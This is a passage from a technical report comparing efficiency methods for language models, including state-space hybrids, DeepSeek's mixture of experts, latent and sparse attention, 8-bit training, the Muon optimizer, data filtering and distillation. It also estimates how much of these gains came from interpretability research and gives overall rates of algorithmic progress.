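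new state = (1 − g) × old state + g × current token

The model computes g, a number between 0 and 1, from the token itself. When g is near 0, the model ignores the token, and when g is near 1, it replaces what it had stored with the token.

Gu and Dao motivated this change with two toy tasks. One was the induction-head task, which they describe as surprisingly predictive of in-context learning. A Mamba model trained on 256-token sequences still solved it on sequences of more than a million tokens, while no other model they tested worked beyond twice its training length. The other task was to copy certain tokens and skip irrelevant ones scattered between them. An older state-space layer scored 18.3% on this task, or 57.0% inside H3's architecture. The new update rule raised these scores to 97.0% and 99.7%.

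Mamba also did well on real text. Its 2.8-billion-parameter version averaged 63.3% on a set of common-sense and reading tests, against 61.7% for Pythia, an open transformer with 6.9 billion parameters trained on the same number of tokens. Mamba generated text five times as fast as transformers of similar size. It matched a more modern transformer recipe at about 1.3 billion parameters, the largest size at which the two were compared.

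These recall results are less conclusive than the million-token figure suggests. The induction task used a vocabulary of only 16 tokens and one question, and this kind of test had made Hyena look better than it was. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) finds that Mamba recognizes repeated patterns but needs longer contexts than a transformer to do so, because it builds up information step by step.

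### Hybrids in current models

All these results suggest a compromise in which most layers use a replacement for attention that needs less compute, and a few keep full attention. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and its successors use this design.

Linear attention, a replacement that dates from 2020, shows how much memory such a mixture can save. It drops the softmax and applies a function φ to each key separately, so a head can add up everything it has read in a single table:

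state = φ(k₁)v₁ + φ(k₂)v₂ + … + φ(kₙ)vₙ

With keys and values of 128 numbers each, every term is a table of 128 × 128 numbers if φ leaves the length of the key unchanged. The eight tables in one layer of the reference model take up 256 KiB however long the text is, as much as the ordinary keys and values of 64 tokens. If 48 of the 64 layers worked this way, the same share as in Qwen3-Next, their tables would need 12 MiB. The other 16 layers would still need 8 GiB at full length, so the cache would shrink to about a quarter of its original size.

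The formula also shows why a few attention layers remain useful. A table of this size can return values without mixing them up for at most 128 keys, because a space of 128 dimensions has at most 128 directions at right angles to one another. A text of 131,072 tokens may well contain more than 128 facts to look up.

DuoAttention could shrink the cache of Llama-3-8B by only about half. A hybrid can go further because the model learns during training to work with less attention. It also makes three quarters fewer comparisons between tokens, both in training and in prompt processing. Training still requires the 6 × parameters × tokens operations, so hybrids help with a shortage of computing power mainly when texts are very long.

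Work on hybrids continues in China and elsewhere. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) cites Kimi Linear, an attention design that the developers of the Chinese Kimi models published in October 2025. It also cites DuoAttention, so there is at least some connection between research on hybrids and research on the roles of individual heads.

Later evidence on H3 and Hyena supports Lawrence Chan's 2023 view that such advances had not reached state-of-the-art models, since both performed worse than a modern transformer in a fair comparison. A major Chinese model family has since adopted more efficient replacements for attention. But this contradicts Chan only if the induction-head work contributed to that adoption, and a hybrid's design alone can't show that it did. In the H3 experiments, a hybrid using a state-space layer that failed the recall tests performed almost as well as one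 using a layer built to pass them.

### What would have happened without induction heads

H3, Hyena and Mamba all used tasks that their designers traced to the induction-head study, and Potts also credits the discovery with BASED, another design of this kind. Anthropic's researchers made the finding by examining model internals, so H3's improvement over older state-space models derives from interpretability research. The designers took a task from the study and compared scores on it, without needing to examine any internals themselves.

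Similar tasks already existed. Arora and colleagues trace associative recall in machine learning back to 1969, and the version that Fu and colleagues used comes from a 2016 paper on neural networks with short-term memory. The induction-head study added a reason to treat recall as central to language models. Researchers could have reached the same conclusion in other ways. The analysis in *Zoology*, for example, compares losses on different groups of tokens, which requires a model's predictions but no knowledge of its attention heads.

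Linear attention and the modern state-space models that H3 improved on both predate the 2022 study. Fu and colleagues say linear attention loosely inspired H3's structure, including its multiplications. Gu and Dao show that the gates in older recurrent networks are a special case of Mamba's update rule, and they call the idea of selecting information "quite natural". By their account, earlier researchers mostly avoided it because it rules out the fast Fourier method and made models too slow. Mamba became practical through hardware engineering, when Gu and Dao found a way to keep the state in the fastest part of a chip's memory.

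The induction-head study therefore likely brought H3 and its successors forward by months, or perhaps a year or two. But hybrids probably did not depend on it. Researchers were already combining Gated State Spaces with attention before H3 appeared, and a developer could have found by trial and error that a few attention layers were enough.

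## Efficiency methods that do not rest on interpretability

DeepSeek is the best case for judging how much more efficient a developer can become without studying its models' internals. It has worked under American chip export controls since its founding in 2023, and it publishes its methods and their measured effects. Most of the figures come from DeepSeek's own comparisons, although anyone can download the models and check some of the figures.

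### Mixture of experts

The experts in a mixture of experts take the place of a layer's single feed-forward block. Most layers of DeepSeek-V3 have 256 experts to choose from, plus a shared one that processes every token:

1. A router compares the token's vector with a learned vector for each expert and computes a score between 0 and 1.
2. The eight experts with the highest scores process the token.
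3. The layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the scores, and the output of the shared expert.

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, according to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It therefore needs about 18 times less arithmetic per token than a dense model of the same size, which would use all its parameters for every token. But the dense model would probably be better than DeepSeek-V3, so the comparison overstates the saving.

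Existing dense models make a fairer comparison. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts V3's training at 250 billion operations per token, compared with 394 billion for a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters and 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. In DeepSeek's tests, V3 was the strongest open base model of its time, ahead of both. But V3 was also trained on different data, so its experts don't explain the whole difference in performance.

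Reducing arithmetic reduces chip time by a smaller proportion. DeepSeek's V2, released in May 2024, used 21 billion of its 236 billion parameters for each token, about a third as many as the company's earlier dense model, which used all 67 billion of its parameters. DeepSeek reported that the chip hours per trillion training tokens fell by only 42.5%, from 300,600 to 172,800. One reason is that V2's experts sit on different chips, which have to send tokens to one another.

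Chips also sit idle if the router sends too few tokens to their experts. Developers usually add a term to the loss that penalizes uneven use, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small number to each expert's score when the router selects experts. After every training step, the software lowers this number by 0.001 for overused experts and raises it by the same amount for underused ones.

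The design's drawback is that it needs a lot of memory. V3's weights take up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter. Five H200s can hold them, while seven H20s could do so only with almost no room left for caches.

The idea of a mixture of experts dates from 1991, and neither the idea nor its later development required looking inside a language model. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces its use in transformers from Google's GShard in 2020 to Mixtral, an open model from January 2024, and concludes that V3's architecture built on earlier work. Developers choose the number and size of experts by training variants and comparing their losses.

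### Latent attention and multi-token prediction

V2 also introduced multi-head latent attention, which stores one short vector c per token and layer instead of separate keys and values for each head. The model computes c from the token's vector h, and can rebuild everything else from it:

c = W × h

key of head i = Kᵢ × c

value of head i = Vᵢ × c

W, Kᵢ and Vᵢ are learned matrices. The software does not even have to rebuild the keys, because for a query q

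q · (Kᵢ × c) = (Kᵢᵀ × q) · c

V3 transforms the query once and compares the result directly with the stored vectors. Rotary position encoding would prevent this, because it rotates each key by an angle that depends on the token's position. V3 therefore keeps position in a separate key of 64 numbers, which all heads share. Together with the 512 numbers in the stored vector c, this makes 576 cached numbers per token and layer.

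Zhao and colleagues' measurements confirm this figure. V3 has 61 layers, and 576 numbers per layer at 2 bytes each make 70,272 bytes per token, the size they report. The Qwen model needs 327,680 bytes per token and the Llama model 516,096. With latent attention, the reference model would need 72 KiB per token instead of 256, and its full-length cache would shrink from 32 GiB to 9. An H200 could then hold seven full-length conversations instead of two, and an H20 three instead of none.

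DeepSeek claimed a larger saving for V2, a cache 93.3% smaller than that of its 67-billion-parameter model. Part of that saving came from storing the cached numbers in about 6 bits instead of 16. By the cache formula, latent attention and V2's fewer layers account for a reduction of 82%, and the lower precision accounts for the rest.

Latent attention comes from linear algebra, where compressing a large matrix into two smaller ones is an old technique. It presumably works because the keys and values of different heads overlap, and researchers had been documenting redundant heads since 2019. But that same year, Shazeer proposed letting all heads share one set of keys and values because reading them from memory took too long. Engineers therefore had a hardware reason to compress the cache of keys and values, and they could test each version by training a model with it.

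Another method usually lets the model generate two tokens for each reading of the weights. V3 has an extra module that predicts the token after the next one, and the main model checks the prediction during its next pass. Zhao and colleagues report that 80% to 90% of the predictions are right and that V3 generates text 1.8 times as fast with the module, though each chip can serve slightly fewer users in total. The method requires no knowledge of what happens inside the model, and DeepSeek adapted it from a technique that trains models to predict several tokens at once.

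### 8-bit training

Before V3, no developer of a large open model had trained it with 8-bit arithmetic, although 8-bit arithmetic is twice as fast as 16-bit. Outliers were one obstacle, because developers usually set a single scale for a whole matrix.

DeepSeek gives every group of 128 activations its own scale, so the 7,168 numbers in each token's vector have 56 scales. Each 128 × 128 block of weights shares one scale. When DeepSeek also tried such blocks for activations, training became unstable.

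When an H800, the version of Nvidia's H100 made for China, adds up products of 8-bit numbers, it keeps only about 14 bits of the running total. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached almost 2%. DeepSeek's software therefore moves the total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. It also keeps the attention computation, the routers and a few other sensitive parts at 16 or 32 bits. In trial runs of about a trillion tokens, on models with about 16 and 230 billion parameters, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss in 16-bit training.

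This method has some connection to interpretability, since DeepSeek cites earlier research on outliers and chose its groups to limit their effect. But the groups work whatever causes the outliers, and chip makers were already building this established idea into their next products. Published work on outliers may have saved DeepSeek some time, but 8-bit training is not an interpretability-derived gain by the definition used here.

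### Hiding communication behind computation

To comply with American rules, Nvidia cut the speed of the H800's links to other chips in the same server from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. This especially slows a mixture of experts, which sends tokens between chips. During V3's training, that communication would have taken about as long as the computation. DeepSeek wrote a scheduling program, DualPipe, that lets the chips compute on one batch of text while they exchange the tokens of another. If the two tasks take equally long and overlap completely, each step takes half the time. But 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip have to handle communication.

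DeepSeek also adapted the model to the hardware. A token's eight experts could be spread over eight servers, which would require eight transfers over the slow network between servers. V3's router is therefore limited to choosing experts on at most four servers for each token. The network carries one copy of the token to each of those servers, and faster links inside the server pass it to the chosen experts.

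A comparison with V2 gives an idea of what 8-bit numbers and better scheduling achieved together. DeepSeek trained both models on H800s:

| | V2 | V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 21 billion | 37 billion |
| Operations per training token | 155 billion | 250 billion |
| Chip hours per trillion tokens | 172,800 | 180,000 |
| Useful operations per chip and second | about 249 trillion | about 386 trillion |

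The last row is calculated from the two above it. V3 needed 61% more arithmetic per token than V2 but only 4% more chip time, so each chip did about 1.55 times as much arithmetic per hour. This is well short of the factor of two that 8-bit arithmetic could give in theory, and some of the gain comes from scheduling.

For V4, DeepSeek divided the experts into small groups so that a chip can compute on one group while tokens for the next are still arriving. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the model ran 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast in general use as strong versions without this overlap, and up to 1.96 times as fast in reinforcement learning and other work that needs quick answers.

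DeepSeek also calculated that the largest V4 model needs one gigabyte per second of link speed for every 6.1 trillion operations per second, and that more brings little benefit. An H20 performs about 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it would need 48 gigabytes per second, roughly what one fast network card provides. All these gains came from measuring how long the hardware spends on each task.

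### What V3's training cost

DeepSeek reports the following chip time for V3, priced at an assumed rent of $2 per hour:

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer contexts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Final training on instructions and preferences | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

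Meta reported about 30.8 million hours on the similar H100 for its Llama model with 405 billion parameters, 11 times as many.

DeepSeek says the total excludes earlier research and trial runs. These were essential to the low cost of the final run, because the company tested each technique on smaller models before combining them in one large run. The total also leaves out salaries and data, and it assumes rented chips. Buying the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used would have cost tens of millions of dollars. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from a model in DeepSeek's R1 series, whose training almost certainly took more than the 5,000 hours counted for the last stage.

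The figure is best read as the cost of repeating a successful run once the training method is known. Zhao and colleagues add that the company's network design could have connected 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" limited it to just over 2,000.

### FlashAttention and learned sparse attention

FlashAttention makes attention faster without changing its result. Tri Dao, who later worked on H3 and Mamba, published it with colleagues in 2022. In a text of 131,072 tokens, a full table of one head's scores would take up 32 GiB at 16 bits, as much as the whole cache of the reference model. Older software wrote such tables to the chip's main memory and read them back. FlashAttention handles the scores in small tiles that fit in the fastest part of the chip's memory. Softmax seems to rule this out, because every weight depends on the sum over all tokens, but the software can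 correct the sum as it goes:

new sum = old sum × exp(old maximum − new maximum) + sum over the new tile of exp(s − new maximum)

The maximum is the highest score so far, and the software rescales the head's partial output in the same way. The method trained a GPT-2 model on texts of about 1,000 tokens up to three times as fast as a common implementation did. Dao and his colleagues found it by analysing how data move through a chip.

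But FlashAttention still compares every token with all earlier ones. To avoid this, DeepSeek trained V3.2 to select the tokens worth attending to. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a small extra network, the indexer, that gives each earlier token a score:

score = w₁ × max(0, q₁ · k) + w₂ × max(0, q₂ · k) + …

Here k is a short key for the earlier token, and each indexer head contributes a query q and a weight w. The main attention then reads only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, which is 1/64 of a 131,072-token context.

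DeepSeek added the indexer to a finished model in two stages. It first froze the model and trained only the indexer, on 2.1 billion tokens, to reproduce the distribution of the model's attention, summed over all heads. It then switched on the selection and trained everything together on another 944 billion tokens, about 6% as many as V3's main training used. The new model performed about as well as its predecessor on standard tests and scored four points higher on an independent test of reasoning over long texts.

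The indexer still has to score every earlier token. Each score takes little computation because the indexer uses few heads and 8-bit numbers, but *IndexCache* (2026) points out that the indexer's computation also grows with the square of the text's length and becomes a significant part of the total for very long texts. The paper proposes reusing one layer's selection in other layers.

V3.2 also has to keep its whole cache, because a later token may select any earlier one. V4 shrinks the cache by merging tokens. Some layers merge every 4 tokens into one entry and then select which entries to read, up to 1,024 in V4-Pro, the larger model. Other layers merge every 128 tokens into one entry and read all the entries, only about 7,800 for a text of a million tokens. Both kinds of layer also read the latest 128 tokens unmerged.

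vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, attributes a factor of 2 in memory to using the same vector as key and value, and a factor of 4 to 128 to merging. With 512 numbers in each entry, V4's two kinds of layer store 66 numbers per token on average, against 576 with V3's latent attention. This matches DeepSeek's report that at a million tokens V4-Pro's cache is 10% the size of V3.2's. Each new token takes 27% as much computation, although V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token and V3.2 only 37 billion.

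Sparse attention is the DeepSeek method that most plausibly rests on interpretability. It works because attention is concentrated on few tokens, which researchers discovered by looking at attention weights. *Native Sparse Attention* (2025), a DeepSeek paper on a forerunner of V3.2's method, plots the attention of a 27-billion-parameter model and reports that neighbouring tokens often received similar scores. According to the paper, this "inspired our design", which selects blocks of neighbouring tokens. OpenAI's Sparse Transformer (2019), one of the first designs of this kind, also drew on attention plots.

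Sparse attention therefore passes the lineage test. The case is weaker on method because the DeepSeek researchers did not explain the clusters, which they say need further study. They used a pattern inside the model as a hint and then relied on training results.

The plots may not have been necessary either, because engineers already had a reason to select blocks: chips read neighbouring data faster than scattered data. *Efficient Attention Mechanisms for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that two other sparse methods use blocks of at least 64 tokens for this reason. V3.2 went back to selecting single tokens. Its indexer learns which ones matter by copying the model's attention, which requires access to internal values but no human understanding of them. Sparse attention is best described as an efficiency gain that interpretability, broadly defined, helped produce.

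### The Muon optimizer

An optimizer is the rule that turns measured errors into changes to the weights during training. The usual one, AdamW, adjusts each weight separately. Muon, which Keller Jordan and others introduced in 2024, treats the weights of a layer as a matrix. The raw update to this matrix is often strong in a few directions and weak in most others. Muon makes the directions about equally strong by bringing the update's singular values close to 1.

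Computing singular values directly would be slow, so V4's version applies a polynomial ten times. In the first eight rounds, each singular value s becomes

3.4445 s − 4.7750 s³ + 2.0315 s⁵

Over four rounds, a weak direction with s = 0.01 rises to 0.034, 0.12, 0.40 and 1.09. In later rounds it moves between about 0.7 and 1.1, and two rounds with other coefficients bring it to 1.00. The procedure consists of matrix multiplications, which AI chips do well. Muon also keeps one running average per weight, while AdamW keeps two. This would reduce the 512 gigabytes of memory needed to train the reference model by up to 128 gigabytes.

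Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, reported in 2025 that Muon matched AdamW with about 52% of the training compute, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.9. Researchers at Stanford later found a much smaller gain when they tuned AdamW with equal care. In their tests, the advantage of optimizers like Muon fell from about 1.4 times at 100 million parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. DeepSeek says it chose Muon for faster and more stable training but does not report the gain separately. Jordan developed Muon through algebra and many short training runs, in a public contest to train a small model as fast as possible.

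### Better data

Developers can also get a better model from the same compute by choosing better training data. For V3, DeepSeek raised the share of mathematics and programming in the data. For V4, it removed automatically generated web pages and collected more long documents, such as scientific papers. It does not report how much compute either change saved.

The best public measurement comes from DataComp-LM, a 2024 project in which researchers trained hundreds of models on differently filtered versions of the same web data. Their best filter was a simple classifier that kept texts resembling good answers to questions. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered data performed about as well on 53 language tasks as Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, using 6.6 times less training compute. Part of that difference is because Meta trained its model for unusually long. The researchers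 found the filter by trial and error, comparing the scores of models trained on each filtered version of the data.

### Distillation

Distillation, the method with which NVIDIA retrained its pruned models, can also use texts that the stronger model writes. DeepSeek uses it mainly between its own models. For V4, it trained separate specialists in mathematics, programming and other fields, then combined them in a single student. The student writes a text, and at every token the training compares its probabilities with those of a specialist:

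loss = sum over possible tokens of p(student) × log(p(student) ÷ p(teacher))

The loss is high when the student assigns a high probability to a token and the teacher assigns it a low one. DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1 shows how much compute distillation can save. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters solved 47.0% of the problems in a mathematics competition after extensive reinforcement learning. The same model solved 72.6% when it was trained instead on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1.

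A developer can also distil a rival's model through its public service, usually in breach of the terms of use. In February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was still distilling OpenAI's models. Later that month Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Chinese government has called such American accusations groundless. Critics replied that American companies had themselves trained on other people's work without permission. In 2025 DeepSeek responded to an earlier accusation by saying that V3's web data contained some text written by OpenAI's models, but that the company had not added such text on purpose.

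Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's figures, which rest on its own analysis of the accounts. The company attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek. That is roughly a fifth as many examples as the R1 experiment used, so training on them could have improved particular skills. But a rival's answers could not have given DeepSeek a smaller cache, 8-bit training or a better schedule for its chips. Withholding interpretability research would not hinder distillation, which needs only the teacher's outputs.

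## The gains compared on one scale

Researchers have a common unit for comparing savings in training, but savings in use need units of their own.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced the compute-equivalent gain. They wanted to compare techniques that developers add to a trained model, such as web browsing or step-by-step reasoning, whose inventors had measured them on different tests. The calculation has four steps:

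1. Train a model with compute C, as efficiently as possible, and measure its performance.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same compute that also uses the technique.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to match the second result.
4. Divide: compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C.

Step 3 requires a curve of performance against compute, and the result depends heavily on the curve's slope. For example, Alibaba's gated attention lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761, which means the loss fell by 0.045. If doubling the training compute would lower the loss by 0.05, the gain is 2^(0.045 ÷ 0.05), or about 1.9. In the test with 3.5 trillion tokens, the loss fell by only 0.008, which gives a gain of 1.1 with the same slope. But extra compute helps less when a small model has already seen a lot of text. If doubling the compute in that test lowered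 the loss by only 0.02, the gain would be 1.3.

The measured gain also depends on the test. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training on carefully cleaned scientific texts gave a gain of about 5 on science and engineering tests and more than 67 on mathematics tests. They ran no experiments, and many of their figures are lower bounds taken from other people's results.

### Measuring savings in use

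The compute-equivalent gain does not capture most of the benefit of a smaller cache. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) calculates the gain for Shazeer's multi-query attention, which shrinks the cache by sharing keys and values. Training took about as long as before, so the gain is roughly 1, but the time to generate a token fell from 46 to 3.8 microseconds, a factor of 12.1.

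When a model is in use, the relevant quantities are memory per user and tokens per second on each chip, both at equal quality. The two can improve by different factors. An H200 that serves two full-length conversations with the reference model reads 133 gigabytes for each round of tokens and produces about 72 tokens per second in total. If the cache shrinks by half, the same two users get about 98 tokens per second, a gain of only 1.35 times, because the chip still has to read all the weights. If the operator fills the freed memory with two more users, the total rises to about 145 tokens per second, twice the original rate.

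Equal quality is a strict condition. StreamingLLM, for example, does not meet it when users ask about text that the software has dropped.

### The methods side by side

Cache sizes in the table refer to the reference model at full length unless stated otherwise. The column on current models covers only open models. A dash marks anything the studies described above do not establish, though others may have measured it. The last column gives the results of the lineage and method tests, followed by the likely delay if nobody had made the finding.

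| Method | Training gain | Saving in use | Quality cost | Leading open models, 2025–2026 | Lineage / method / delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | none | cache 128 times smaller | older text lost | windows in some layers only | yes / yes / months |
| Learned sinks, with windows in half the layers | – | cache 2 times smaller | none reported | gpt-oss, MiMo-V2-Flash; DeepSeek-V4 (sinks) | partly / partly / little |
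| Training without outliers | – | up to 2 times faster arithmetic at 8 bits | – | Qwen3-Next (gate) | yes / yes / little |
| Gated attention | perplexity 0.8% to 4.4% lower | none; under 2% slower | none | Qwen3-Next to Qwen3.8 | no / no / none |
| Head-specific caches | none | cache 2 to 3 times smaller | up to 1.4 points on long-text tests | – | yes / yes / short |
| Layer removal | none | about 1.2 times faster | severe in writing tasks | – | yes / partly / days |
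| Expert pruning | none | about half the memory for weights | small in programming | – | no / no / – |
| Pruning with retraining | 1.8 for a family of three models | – | – | – | no / no / – |
| H3 and Hyena | 1.25 at best | state of fixed size or faster long texts | worse than a modern transformer | – | yes / yes / months to 2 years |
| Mamba | about 1 | 5 times faster generation | recall uncertain | – | partly / partly / little |
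| Attention hybrids | – | cache 4 times smaller | none in small tests | Qwen3-Next to Qwen3.8 | unproven / no / none |
| Shared key-value heads | about 1 | up to 12.1 times faster generation | slight | many, in groups | no / no / – |
| Latent attention | – | cache 3.6 times smaller | – | DeepSeek-V3, V3.2 | no / no / – |
| Learned sparse attention | 0.5 to 7, depending on scale and study | reads 1/64 of the cached tokens | none on standard tests | DeepSeek-V3.2, V4 | yes / weak / little |
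| Mixture of experts | 2 to 11 | less arithmetic, more memory | – | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi | no / no / – |
| 8-bit training and scheduling | 1.55 in chip time | – | loss within 0.25% | DeepSeek-V3 | partly / no / – |
| Multi-token prediction | – | 1.8 times faster generation | none | DeepSeek-V3 | no / no / – |
| FlashAttention | 1 in arithmetic, 2 to 4 in time | – | none | widespread | no / no / – |
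| Muon | 1.1 to 1.9 | none | none | DeepSeek-V4 | no / no / – |
| Data filtering | up to 6.6 | none | none | DeepSeek-V4 | no / no / – |
| Distillation | about 10, without the teacher's cost | better small models | – | DeepSeek-V4 | no / no / – |

The methods that most plausibly came from interpretability save almost nothing in training, except for Hyena, whose 1.25-fold gain comes with worse predictions than a modern transformer's. These methods save more in use, typically reducing memory for long texts by a factor of 2 or 3, but latent attention and hybrids save as much or more.

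The range for mixture of experts comes from two very different estimates. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) takes the low one from earlier research. The high one comes from Sanderson and colleagues, who compare DeepSeek-V3's chip hours with those of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, so it also includes the effects of 8-bit arithmetic, scheduling and different data. They also mention an earlier DeepSeek mixture-of-experts model that matched a dense Llama 2 model using 40% of the compute, a factor of 2.5, which suggests that the true gain is nearer the low end.

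### How fast algorithms improve overall

Whether a gain of 1.25 or 2 is large depends on how quickly the whole field becomes more efficient. The best-known estimate is in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho of the research institute Epoch AI and others. They fitted statistical models to data on language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the training compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). Efficiency therefore grows by a factor of 2.7 per year, usually rounded to 3, with a confidence interval of 1.8 to 6.4.

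In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho has since pointed out that this estimate treats all developers as equally efficient at any given time, although some have better algorithms and data than others. He cites the economist Parker Whitfill's argument that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took a different approach. They first used 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale of capability, and then related capability to training compute:

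capability = k × log(compute) + b

The variable k is the benefit of more compute, and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. In the best models b rose by 0.297 per year, and k averaged 0.168, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about 6 per year (exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168)). But k was estimated from only three families of Llama models, with four models each. The Llama 2 family gives a factor of 4, and the Llama 3.1 family gives about 20. Including statistical uncertainty widens the range to 1 to 50. The calculation also assumes that algorithms help equally at every scale, which the researchers had too little data to test.

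*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, gives the highest of the three estimates. This estimate measures catch-up, the fall in compute needed for a capability after somebody has first reached it. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, the paper draws a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached that score with the least compute so far. The compute needed fell by a factor of 16 per year on the median line and by a factor of 57 on a weighted average of the lines.

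The individual lines ranged from a factor of 2 to almost 30,000. The steepest began with xAI's Grok 3, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less estimated compute, though algorithms had not improved that much in a week. The full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the author's own estimate as 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. Catch-up also includes models distilled from stronger ones, which Ho and colleagues tried to exclude, and it does not count the extra compute that reasoning models spend on each answer. Figures of 16 or 60 therefore do not contradict figures of 3 or 6.

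Any of these rates can turn a one-time gain into months of ordinary progress:

months = 12 × log(gain) ÷ log(yearly factor)

If AI efficiency improves by a factor of 3 per year, Hyena's 1.25-fold gain equals 2.4 months of progress, and a twofold gain equals 7.6 months. At a factor of 6 per year, they equal 1.5 and 4.6 months.

### Where past gains came from

Gundlach and colleagues tried to divide the progress up to 2023 among individual innovations. They trained small models with and without particular changes, and compared how quickly different designs improved as compute grew. Their starting point was the LSTM, the type of network that was standard for language before the transformer. At the compute levels of 2023 they arrive at the following breakdown, where the shares refer to logarithms because the factors multiply:

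| Change | Factor | Share |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Other changes they counted, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The first two gains, 88% of the total, grow with scale. In a tiny training run of about 10¹⁵ operations, all the tested changes together reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9. Developers could switch to transformers once and then gain more from that switch each time they trained with more compute, so the field's measured efficiency could rise without a steady supply of new ideas.

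These figures involve a lot of extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 compute level is about five orders of magnitude above the largest LSTM runs. The 22,000-fold gain implied by the 2024 estimate is also 6.5 times the total. Better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, many small improvements or errors in either calculation could explain the difference.

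Data may explain a large part of the gains. The September 2026 experiment *Pretraining progress is mostly data* combined public training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. For models trained with 10¹⁹ operations, newer data gave a gain of 12.0 and newer recipes gave 3.7. These models were small, though, and poor text may harm large models less.

All these studies omit most of the savings in cache memory. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, estimates that changes to the learning algorithm have improved efficiency by less than a factor of 10 since 2018, excluding the transformer itself. It puts latent attention and other methods that make long contexts practical in a separate category, which it describes as very important but does not quantify. The post also cites another study by Gundlach and others, which found that open models become about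 3 times more efficient to use each year after allowing for cheaper hardware. It attributes most of this to distillation. At that rate, halving the cache would equal at most about eight months of progress, and less for users with short texts.

### What developers short of compute can gain

If the largest gains appear only at large scale, a developer with few chips cannot benefit from them. Sanderson and colleagues therefore distinguish "compute-independent" advances, which help at every scale, from "compute-dependent" ones. They tested several on models with about 50 and 110 million parameters:

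| Change | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The researchers conclude that restrictions on hardware cannot stop all progress, because the first three changes helped even tiny models. But the combined gain from those changes fell by about half when the model doubled in size, which seems inconsistent with the label "compute-independent". Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and each run stopped after 50,000 of the roughly 600,000 steps that full training would take. Sparse attention also did poorly in these tests, although the researchers derive a gain of 4.8 to 7 from other people's work, which used longer texts or larger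 models.

The Sanderson team found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and confirm, as one member explains in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. A laboratory that can only run small tests might reject an idea like sparse attention.

Chinese developers can train models at large scale. DeepSeek-V3's main training took about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly 300 times the training compute at which Gundlach and colleagues calculate their 3,360-fold gain. So DeepSeek could use past scale-dependent advances. A chip shortage would mainly make it harder for DeepSeek to find and use advances that become useful at a still larger scale.

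*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts Gundlach and colleagues' finding but suggests that researchers may have developed algorithms that favour large scale because compute was growing. If so, developers with little compute might find more improvements that work at their scale than the historical record implies.

### Why the factors do not multiply

Multiplying the gains in the table would probably overstate what a developer could achieve by combining them. Gundlach and colleagues' separate gains multiply to 21.7, but a model with all their changes gained only 7.9. In the data experiment, the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 multiply to 44, but the measured joint improvement was a factor of 1.57 per year, or about 15 over the six years. Sanderson and colleagues' three changes came closer, with a joint gain of 3.48 against a product of 3.65.

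Savings multiply when they reduce different terms in the cache formula. Keeping a full cache for only half the heads shrinks the reference model's cache from 32 to about 16 GiB, and storing the numbers in 4 bits instead of 16 shrinks it again to about 4 GiB. The first method reduces the number of heads with long caches, and the second reduces the bytes per number. Their errors may add up, however.

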